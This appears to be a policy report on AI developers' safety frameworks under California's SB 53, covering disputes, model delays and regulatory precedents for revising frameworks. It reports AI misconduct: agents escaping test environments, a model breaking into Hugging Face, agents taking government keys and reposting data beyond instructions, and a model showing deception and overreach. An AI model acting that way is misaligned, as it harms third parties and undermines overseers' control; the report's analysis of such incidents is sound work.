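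These are good reasons to have a second document, but they don't explain why the firmest promises should be missing from the one the law enforces. OpenAI could have copied the promise to halt into the Frontier Governance Framework and limited it there to the models that SB 53 covers, because the law lets developers promise more than the minimum it requires.

A better defence of the split is that companies might promise less if every promise carried a penalty. Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. The public might be better off with a firm voluntary promise than a vague legally binding one. But accepting this defence means accepting that companies are less willing to make firm promises when a court could enforce them.

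### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

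The missing misalignment safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone required them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

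Gallagher found a tension in that safety report. The introduction says OpenAI was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, but a later page acknowledges that these safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Critics rejected OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. But OpenAI has some independent support. AI Lab Watch, which had no interest in excusing the company, had raised the same doubt about the wording ten months before the issue affected a release.

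OpenAI's case is weaker on whether the model had the relevant ability. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. On OpenAI's reading, the duty also depended on a threshold for long-range autonomy, but this is one of the research categories for which the Preparedness Framework sets none.

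OpenAI was more cautious about other abilities than about autonomy. In its later legal document, it wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. If it had done the same for autonomy, it would probably have had to add the safeguards.

OpenAI interpreted its own rule in a report that accompanied the release, and its interpretation allowed the release. SB 53 required nothing further if OpenAI was only explaining what the framework had always meant, but if it changed the rule, the change may have been a material modification, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify as a revision. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should at least have clarified the wording before releasing the model.

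SB 53 probably enforced the Preparedness Framework at the time, because OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework until almost four months later. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In the reply that Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant but did not deny that the law applied to it.

No official ruling settled the matter. The Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

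A similar dispute arose in July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin thought the model appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI planned to have the required safeguards before proceeding. The Midas Project's founder also thought a plain reading put the model at that level. By then OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal document. Even if both critics were right and OpenAI should have halted development, the rule it would have broken was no longer part of its framework under SB 53.

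### Investigations and court cases

No one appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on what a company's framework requires. The duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but mainly under older laws. The state had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident by September. At the end of that month, his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for documents and said the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

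The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and did not follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

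The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and that OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state could still, in principle, use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim in this case.

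The lawsuit may also affect the companies' frameworks. If a court accepts that OpenAI broke the law by misleading the public about its safeguards, the same argument could apply to promises in any public document, even a voluntary one. Companies would then gain less legal protection by keeping their firmest promises out of the framework the law requires. The state is also asking for an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas a breach of SB 53 leads only to a fine.

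Other authorities have relied on general consumer law. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General demanded that OpenAI appear in an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

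### The incentive to write vaguely

A developer that is liable for breaking its own promises has a reason to word them vaguely. Suppose two companies each test the safeguards of a biology model for 280 hours and then release it. The first had promised at least 300 hours of testing, and the second had promised "appropriate" testing. The first company has broken its framework, and its timesheets prove it. To win a case against the second, the state would have to persuade a court that 280 hours was not appropriate, despite testimony from the company's experts that it was. Only the first company is likely to face a penalty, even though both did the same amount of testing.

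The penalty would be small for a large developer. Gallagher compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A proven breach could do more damage through bad publicity or as evidence in a larger lawsuit.

Two of Gallagher's other cases show how much the wording matters. In August 2025 the AI company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone could see that this was over the limit, so xAI had to argue that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%.

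Google's promise was less precise. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". After Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode in February 2026, the mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. Gallagher suspected that the mode was running on a new model, which Google announced a week later. The jump in the score looks material, but Google did not say what the additional evaluations were, so outsiders could not determine whether it had broken its promise.

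In April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI wrote that a model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In May 2026, it wrote in its legal document that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" for the risks its models pose. The Midas Project, a watchdog, could build a case on the 2025 sentence because that sentence specified a rating, a kind of safeguard and a point in time. With only the 2026 sentence, the watchdog would have had to argue that OpenAI's other safeguards were not appropriate.

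One would expect this if liability encourages vague writing, but it does not prove that liability was the cause. The 2026 document is also a summary for the EU Code, and summaries tend to be less specific. OpenAI has kept the 2025 sentence in the Preparedness Framework. Companies were also making their commitments vaguer before they faced any such liability. Anthropic removed its minimum number of hours for expert testing in October 2024, almost a year before California enacted SB 53.

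Even without any law, commercial pressure can lead a company to weaken its safety framework. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company under such pressure can relieve it by loosening the promise, and legal liability adds another reason to do so.

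Parts of OpenAI's legal document are specific. It gives exact deadlines for publishing changes and for the yearly assessment, and its tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons are about as specific as the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The laws require much of this detail, since California sets the deadlines and the EU Code requires measurable tiers. The document is least specific about which safeguards a model needs at each tier, which is the part most likely to delay a release.

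The laws could therefore weaken the incentive by requiring more detail about safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins to carry out SB 53. From January 2027, New York will require companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. If its Attorney General decides that "appropriate safety mitigations" does not meet that standard, OpenAI will have to write something more specific, and could then be penalized for breaking it.

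## Whether a framework has ever delayed a model

No official has yet penalised a developer for breaking its framework, so the best evidence on whether a framework can slow a company down comes from the companies' own decisions. In 2026, companies released several models late or with restrictions. Only one of those delays, to OpenAI's Astra in August and September, is clearly linked to a rule in a published framework, and that rule could have delayed the model by at most 27 days.

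### What would count as evidence

A claim that a framework delayed a model is convincing only if the developer held the model back, a term in the framework called for the delay, and no other cause, such as an incident, a government order or a commercial choice, explains it better.

GPT-5.6 does not count as a model delayed by its developer's framework, because a government request explains its slow release better. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, but its framework allows it to release a High model that has adequate safeguards.

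It gets harder when several causes overlap. Suppose Kestrel, the invented biology model, would be ready for release on 1 June. An accident during testing forces the developer to repair its systems until 1 August, and the safeguards its framework requires take until 1 September. The framework's own contribution is the actual release date minus the date on which the model would have come out without the framework:

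1 September − 1 August = one month

The developer could truthfully say that it waited three months for its safeguards, but the accident alone would have delayed the model for two of those months. If the repairs had lasted until October, the framework would have added no further delay. An outsider needs all three dates to work this out, and developers rarely publish any of them.

### How OpenAI paused work on Astra

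The pauses began in July, after a different OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training, while it isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring.

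On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced the finding the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that given the model's cyber capabilities the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported.

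By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of workloads until staff moved them into more secure environments. Safety and alignment research had priority. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Altman said he still expected a new model soon and that the slowdown would affect later releases.

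OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

### What the new safeguards cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads.

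If a developer has a fixed amount of computing power for running its models, a 20% overhead reduces the useful work to

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83%

of what it was. A job that depended entirely on that computing power would take twelve weeks instead of ten. A real training run would slow down less, because much of its computing power goes into updating the model, which this overhead does not cover. Still, a pause ends after two weeks, whereas monitoring slows every run for as long as the company keeps it.

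The framework's rule on Critical models does not account for most of this cost, because OpenAI also monitors models rated only High, such as Sol. The finding of 7 August led OpenAI to extend the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools.

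### How much of the delay came from the framework

The Hugging Face incident explains the two-week pause better than the framework does. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates OpenAI's first halt to July, before the company reached its finding about Astra. OpenAI's September announcement also described the pause as a response to the incident. Its August post was less clear because it gave both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down.

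The work that OpenAI stopped on 7 August is much more closely tied to the framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acted on test results for an ability that has a threshold in the framework. At that threshold, the framework calls for a halt to development and for safeguards before release. Altman also gave the model's cyber abilities as the reason for waiting.

However, OpenAI did not halt all of Astra's development. Within a day of its finding, it had announced stricter controls and stopped only the work that fell short of them. If those controls counted as the missing Critical standard, the framework called for a complete halt for less than a day. Any further delay came from meeting the controls and testing the model's protections.

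OpenAI did not publish the date on which it would otherwise have released Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how long that delay was. The model came out 27 days after the warning, so the warning delayed it by at most 27 days and may have delayed it by much less. About three weeks after one of its models attacked another company, OpenAI would probably have tested a stronger hacking model with unusual care even without a framework.

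It is harder to tell whether the framework caused the hold on the largest training run. OpenAI said it was setting higher standards for the environments in which it trains future versions of Astra, and both the incident and the possible Critical rating gave it a reason to do so. According to Axios, the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

Political pressure may also have contributed. TechSpot noted that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The threat came too late to explain the July pause, and probably too late to explain the 7 August decision, but it could have affected how long OpenAI held back its largest run.

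Some people online suspected a commercial motive. Liu reports commenters asking what evidence outsiders could check, and whether AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed. Its revenue had grown from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion between the first and second quarters, while its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This gave OpenAI reason to avoid real delays, but also to present an embarrassing delay as caution. The suspicion is not very plausible for Astra, which was evidently working well enough to break into a hardened browser. It is harder to dismiss for the larger run, about which OpenAI has published much less.

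The framework probably delayed Astra a little. OpenAI had made the relevant threshold easier to reach in its 2025 revision, so this may be a rare example of a revision that slowed a model down.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the alignment bar

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. The incidents are the obvious explanation for this pause, and OpenAI did not refer to any threshold in the statement Condon quotes.

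Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model was more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had also found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back.

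This is the clearest example of a developer holding back a model, because the company cancelled a planned release over the model's test results. It is much less clear that the framework required the cancellation.

Version 2 of the OpenAI framework has no tracked category for deception. Deception falls under undermining safeguards, which is a research category. The suggested response for that category is a safeguards case that holds up despite such undermining. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, a high level of deception could have invalidated that case, and OpenAI's own rules would have required it to delay the model.

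But in the remarks Beaumont quotes, Jain spoke of the company's "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" and did not mention the framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as part of an approach that went beyond the framework. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices in training. The model therefore seems to have failed a standard that was at least partly unpublished. OpenAI's legal framework document also covers loss of control, but Jain does not mention that document in the quoted remarks either.

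OpenAI's unpublished standard was strict enough to stop a release that the published text might have allowed. But OpenAI could lower that standard without revising any document, and outsiders would have no earlier wording to compare with the new practice.

Outside pressure may have contributed to this decision too. OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when lawmakers were already calling for the industry to slow down. But Jain's explanation concerned specific behaviour of the model, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have done something less drastic than cancelling a flagship release.

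### Anthropic's ASL-3 activation

In May 2025, a term in Anthropic's framework clearly applied to Claude Opus 4 but did not visibly delay it. The policy called for safeguards when the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. Staff could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with chemical and biological weapons, so the company applied the safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

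Anthropic released the model on 22 May with the safeguards already in place, and it had not missed an announced release date. There are at least three possible explanations. The filters might have been ready before the model was. Anthropic might have held the model back until the filters were ready, without announcing the delay. Or it might have finished on time only because it had loosened its insider-security standard eight days earlier, in which case its ability to revise the framework prevented a delay.

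Anthropic credits its policy with getting the filters built. That is a real effect on safety, but the policy did not delay the model if the engineers started early enough to keep the release on schedule.

Anthropic held back more in 2026. It restricted the release of Mythos, and Semafor compared this with OpenAI's limited release of Astra, which suggests that cyber abilities were the concern. Anthropic's policy no longer listed any cyber threshold by then, so if those abilities were the reason, no rule in the policy required the restriction. Anthropic also delayed its next model's main training run by six weeks without a policy rule requiring it, and Dario Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary precaution.

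### Google's two weeks with Gemini 4 Argon

The nearest case at Google DeepMind is Gemini 4 Argon, which the company withheld from the public for about two weeks from 30 September 2026 over safety concerns. Google's framework could cause such a delay, because it requires a governance body to approve a safety case before the company externally releases a model at a critical level for misuse.

Attributing the delay to that term requires knowing that Argon had reached a critical level and that the reviewers had not yet approved its safety case. Without that information, the two weeks could equally reflect the caution any software company might take with a product launch.

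### Two readings of the record

| Case | What the developer held back | Framework term that called for it | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing visible | Yes, ASL-3 safeguards | Not needed |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Wider access | None known | Government request |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, from July 2026 | Two weeks of training | None known | Hugging Face incident |
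| Astra, August 2026 | Some internal work and the release | Yes, the Critical threshold | Partly the same incident |
| OpenAI's largest run, August 2026 | The run, until 28 August | Possibly the Critical threshold | The incident, and perhaps politics |
| OpenAI's latest models, September 2026 | Training | None known | Incidents on government websites |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The October release | Possibly the safeguards case | An unpublished alignment standard |
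| Mythos, 2026 | Wider access | Apparently none | The company's own caution |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Public access for two weeks | Unknown | A cautious launch |

One reading of these cases is that a framework prepares a company to stop when it sees danger. OpenAI had defined Critical cyber capability sixteen months before it built a model that had it. It therefore had tests to run, a group of senior staff assigned to judge the results, and a public rule that would have been embarrassing to ignore. OpenAI says the framework had already guided it in a similar way in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. Without such preparation, a company might spend the first weeks after an alarming result arguing about how serious it was.

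A more sceptical reading is that companies delay models when they choose to and cite the framework when it supports the decision. Most of the delays in the table had no basis in a framework term, or none that anyone has identified. Where a term did apply, the company decided what would satisfy it. When a dispute arose over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous rule as allowing the release it had just made.

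The sceptical reading fits more of the cases, but it does not explain Astra well. If OpenAI had only wanted an excuse to slow down, the Hugging Face incident would have been enough. It did not need to declare that its next product had reached the most dangerous level in its own framework, which invited closer scrutiny from regulators. The rating followed from a definition OpenAI had published earlier, and would have been hard to avoid given the test results.

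The two readings also predict different timing. A company driven by its framework should stop when a model crosses a threshold, whether or not there has been a recent incident, while one driven by events and public pressure should stop soon after embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's stops clustered between July and September 2026, which favours the second reading. But its models were also improving quickly in those months, and the ability that made Astra Critical is closely related to the one that made the incidents possible. With so few cases, so close together, the timing can't show which reading is right.

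A more telling case would be a company that badly wanted to release a model but waited because its safeguards fell short of a precise written rule. Astra comes closest. Altman wanted to make it generally available and OpenAI held it back, but the rule was not precise, and the company both set the standard and judged when it had met it. None of the cases shows what a developer would do if its framework required a six-month delay while a competitor was about to release a similar model.

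The public record is also selective. Companies announce some pauses, but they have little reason to announce that they cancelled a weaker model or moved a date that nobody outside knew about. Frameworks could therefore have caused more delays than the table suggests, but they could also have caused none, if Astra's engineers would have needed all 27 days anyway. Settling this would require the companies' internal release schedules and the advice that safety staff gave before each decision. California has demanded documents from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and its lawsuit could eventually make some of those records public.

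## Rules that could stop a developer from loosening its framework

A developer will keep a burdensome promise in its framework if changing the promise would be harder than keeping it. Penalties for breaking a framework barely affect that choice, because a developer can avoid them by revising the text first. Damage to the company's reputation, the effort of getting internal approval, and any required wait before the new text applies can all make revision harder.

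### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose Kestrel is finished on 1 June, but the framework demands safeguards that will take another 12 weeks. Each week of delay costs the developer $20 million, so keeping the promise costs

12 × $20 million = $240 million

Dropping the promise would cost the developer $100 million in lost trust, angry staff and board time. If the new text applies at once, the developer saves $140 million by revising. Raising the fine for a breach from $1 million to $1 billion would only give the developer another reason to revise the text before the release.

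A waiting period changes the sum, because the developer loses sales while it waits. If it must give 60 days' notice, revising costs

$100 million + (60 ÷ 7) × $20 million ≈ $271 million

This is more than $240 million, so the developer keeps its promise and finishes the safeguards. A notice period can therefore delay a model for longer than the notice period lasts. But if delay costs more than about $29 million a week, revising becomes cheaper again, and the developer releases Kestrel after 60 days. A close race with a competitor could easily push the cost that high.

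Outsiders don't know the real figures, least of all for damage to reputation. That damage presumably shrinks as more companies loosen their frameworks, since each can point to the others. A useful test of a rule is therefore how much delay it guarantees when the developer doesn't care about its reputation and wants to release Kestrel as soon as it legally can.

| Rule on revisions | Earliest release | Delay |
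|---|---|---|
| Notice within 30 days after the change | 2 June | One day |
| 60 days' advance notice | 31 July | 60 days |
| Outside approval, which the body grants after four weeks | 29 June | Four weeks |
| Outside approval, which the body refuses | 24 August | 12 weeks |

California has the first rule, and New York will have it from January 2027.

Requiring advance notice would delay a release by at most the length of the notice period. A developer that realises in March that its safeguards will be late can give notice then and still release Kestrel on 1 June. The public would still learn two months ahead that the company meant to drop a protection. The rule would also have to stop developers from keeping a notice permanently open, for instance by having notices lapse after a few months.

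### Changing a nuclear plant

American nuclear operators can make some changes to a plant on their own but need the regulator's permission for others. Each operator has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the calculations that show it is safe. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) allows an operator to depart from that report without permission unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria.

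The operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of eight criteria. Four cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or severity of accidents or malfunctions. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The other two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from the method the operator used to show that the plant was safe. The operator must record why each change made without an amendment did not need one, and must report these changes at least every two years.

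The criteria on limits and methods would transfer well to AI. A capability threshold is a kind of limit, so a developer under a similar rule would need permission to raise one, even if it thought the added risk was tiny. Tests for dangerous abilities are methods of evaluation, and a nuclear operator can change part of its method without permission only if the results are conservative or essentially the same. Such a rule would have caught the sort of change Anthropic made when it replaced its autonomy tests under its first policy.

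The criteria on accident frequency would be much harder to apply. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody can calculate how much a higher biology threshold adds to the yearly chance of an attack. The nuclear rule also has a weakness that AI regulators should avoid. The operator compares each change with a report that already includes its earlier changes, so a series of minimal increases could add up to a large one.

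The biggest difference is that a nuclear operator starts with a licence, and the rule protects a description of the plant that the regulator has already examined. No American regulator has approved an AI developer's framework, so a rule against departing from the current text would protect whatever the developer had written.

### Changing an oil platform's safety case

British law is stricter about offshore oil and gas installations. Each needs a safety case that the regulator has accepted. To make a material change to it, the operator must submit the new version, with the revisions clearly marked, at least three months beforehand, unless the regulator sets a shorter period. The change has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Moving a production platform to a new location counts as material, for example, but work on a well does not. The regulator can also order a revision the operator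 has not proposed.

*Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the industry's trade body, OEUK, quotes official guidance that safety cases are meant to be "living" documents. Anthropic also calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "living document". The British example shows that an operator can keep a document up to date without being free to loosen it immediately.

Under the British rule, Kestrel's developer would gain nothing by revising its framework, even if the regulator was certain to agree, because three months (about 13 weeks) is longer than the safeguards would take.

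But a three-month wait matters much less for an oil platform, which may operate for decades, than for an AI model that its developer may replace within the year. Anthropic published four revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026. If each had counted as material and had to wait three months, Anthropic would have submitted the second and third before the first took effect. The British regulator can also draw on a long record of fires, blowouts and structural collapses, whereas an AI regulator would often have to judge a revision about a harm that has never happened.

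### Changing a privacy policy

The third precedent concerns a promise that no law had required. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products, told parents on its website that it would not sell, rent or loan their personal information without explicit consent. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2004), the company began renting out customers' details in April 2003, including the age ranges and sex of their children. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed it to share names, addresses and phone numbers. It did not notify its customers, and it kept renting out information collected under the old promise until about 1 July.

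The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Gateway contradicted the policy then in force by renting the data before June. It separately alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, because doing so was likely to cause substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. It also alleged that Gateway's promise to notify customers of material changes was misleading, because Gateway did not notify them.

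Gateway settled without admitting to breaking the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2004) made the company give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The order also barred Gateway, for twenty years, from applying a material change in its privacy policy to information it already held unless the customer actively agreed. Gateway could still write a weaker policy for new customers. The FTC described the case as its first over a material change to a privacy policy, but the case settled, so no court tested the unfairness argument.

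The equivalent for AI would be to bar a developer from applying a looser framework to a model that has already crossed a threshold under the old one. Kestrel's developer could raise the threshold for Kestrel's successor, but Kestrel would still have to wait the full 12 weeks. The rule targets the most suspicious revisions, which a company makes when it already knows which model they will help. It would need a firm definition of a new model, since the developer could otherwise evade it by retraining Kestrel for a day and renaming it.

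The legal argument would be harder to make against a developer than against Gateway. Parents gave Gateway their details in return for a promise, and each could agree to new terms. A framework protects the whole public, most of whom never gave the developer anything, and nobody could collect their consent. An agency could more easily reuse the FTC's argument about notice. If a developer promises to publish each revision by a certain date and fails to, it has misled people much as Gateway did.

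### When companies' own plans work

Governments often require companies to write their own safety plans. A government can tell companies which technology to use or what results to achieve, or it can make them analyse their own risks and plan how to control them. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that requiring plans is most useful when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and regulators can't easily measure the results. Food safety is a standard example. Processors look for the points in production where contamination could occur and write a plan for controlling each one.

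Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Safeguards change from year to year, and a regulator can't judge a developer by counting catastrophes, because the aim is to prevent all of them.

Some evidence suggests that required planning works. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied toxic releases from about 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted laws requiring plants to review their processes and plan how to pollute less. Plants under these laws cut their releases more than other plants did, even though at least one of these states, Massachusetts, did not require plants to carry out their plans.

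A likely reason is that planning revealed waste, and plants saved money by using less of an expensive chemical. Something similar may happen when a framework prompts engineers to build filters early. But this is weak evidence that a plan would make a company accept a long delay, which would save it nothing. Plants also had to report their releases every year, so outsiders could see whether pollution fell. AI developers have no comparable figure for catastrophic risk.

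Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite expected such rules to suit each company better than general ones and to adapt faster, but recognised that companies would try to write self-serving rules and that agencies would have far more rules to check.

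California's SB 53 has the first and last of these elements but does not require the agency's approval. This omission matters more than the size of the fine, because an agency that has approved a rule has a reason to object when the company weakens it.

Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that persuasion works best when the regulator has severe sanctions in reserve. The EU comes closer to this than California, since the European Commission can recall a model.

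### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely copies the state laws' rules on revisions, including the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for justifying a material modification. The bill does not require developers to give advance notice of a revision or get approval for it. But if officials raise the size thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, they must publish the change at least 180 days before it takes effect.

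The bill improves on the state laws by defining a material modification as a significant change, including one to how the developer assesses or reduces catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write criteria for applying that definition. Together, the definition and criteria would make it harder for a company to call a weaker security standard a minor revision.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which developers could not remove through revisions. Their effect would depend on what they contain. A requirement to have a threshold for biological weapons would let Kestrel's developer raise its threshold, but a requirement for particular safeguards would not. The minimum requirements must also cover how developers update their frameworks, so the Under Secretary could perhaps use them to require advance notice of changes, though a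 company might reply that Congress had already chosen notice 30 days after a change.

The bill would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. This audit would not catch a loosening, and it might even reward one, because a weaker framework is easier to follow. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework itself was adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and could recommend changes.

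Suppose Kestrel's developer drops its promise on 1 June and releases the model the next day. The verifier must report at least every six months, so its next regular report could come as late as November. If the verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days, but Kestrel would already be on sale. The developer would have to describe its response to any recommended changes. The bill lists penalties for failing to respond but not for responding inadequately, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

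The Secretary of Commerce could stop Kestrel, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. One final order would therefore outlast the 12 weeks of safeguard work. But a promise to delay is most useful when the danger is plausible and has not been shown to be imminent, and the Secretary would then have no power to act.

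A breach of the framework could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $84 million over 12 weeks. That is far more than California's maximum for a single violation, but the penalty still would not apply to a developer that revised its framework first.

The federal bill would also override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, including California's ban on giving misleading reasons for revising a framework. Its own bans on misleading statements by developers cover transparency reports on new models and responses to a verifier. A company that gave a false reason for loosening its framework might therefore face less legal risk than it does now, although general consumer law would still apply.

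### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader June draft by the same two sponsors. That draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws, also relied on a yearly review and on publishing material modifications. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

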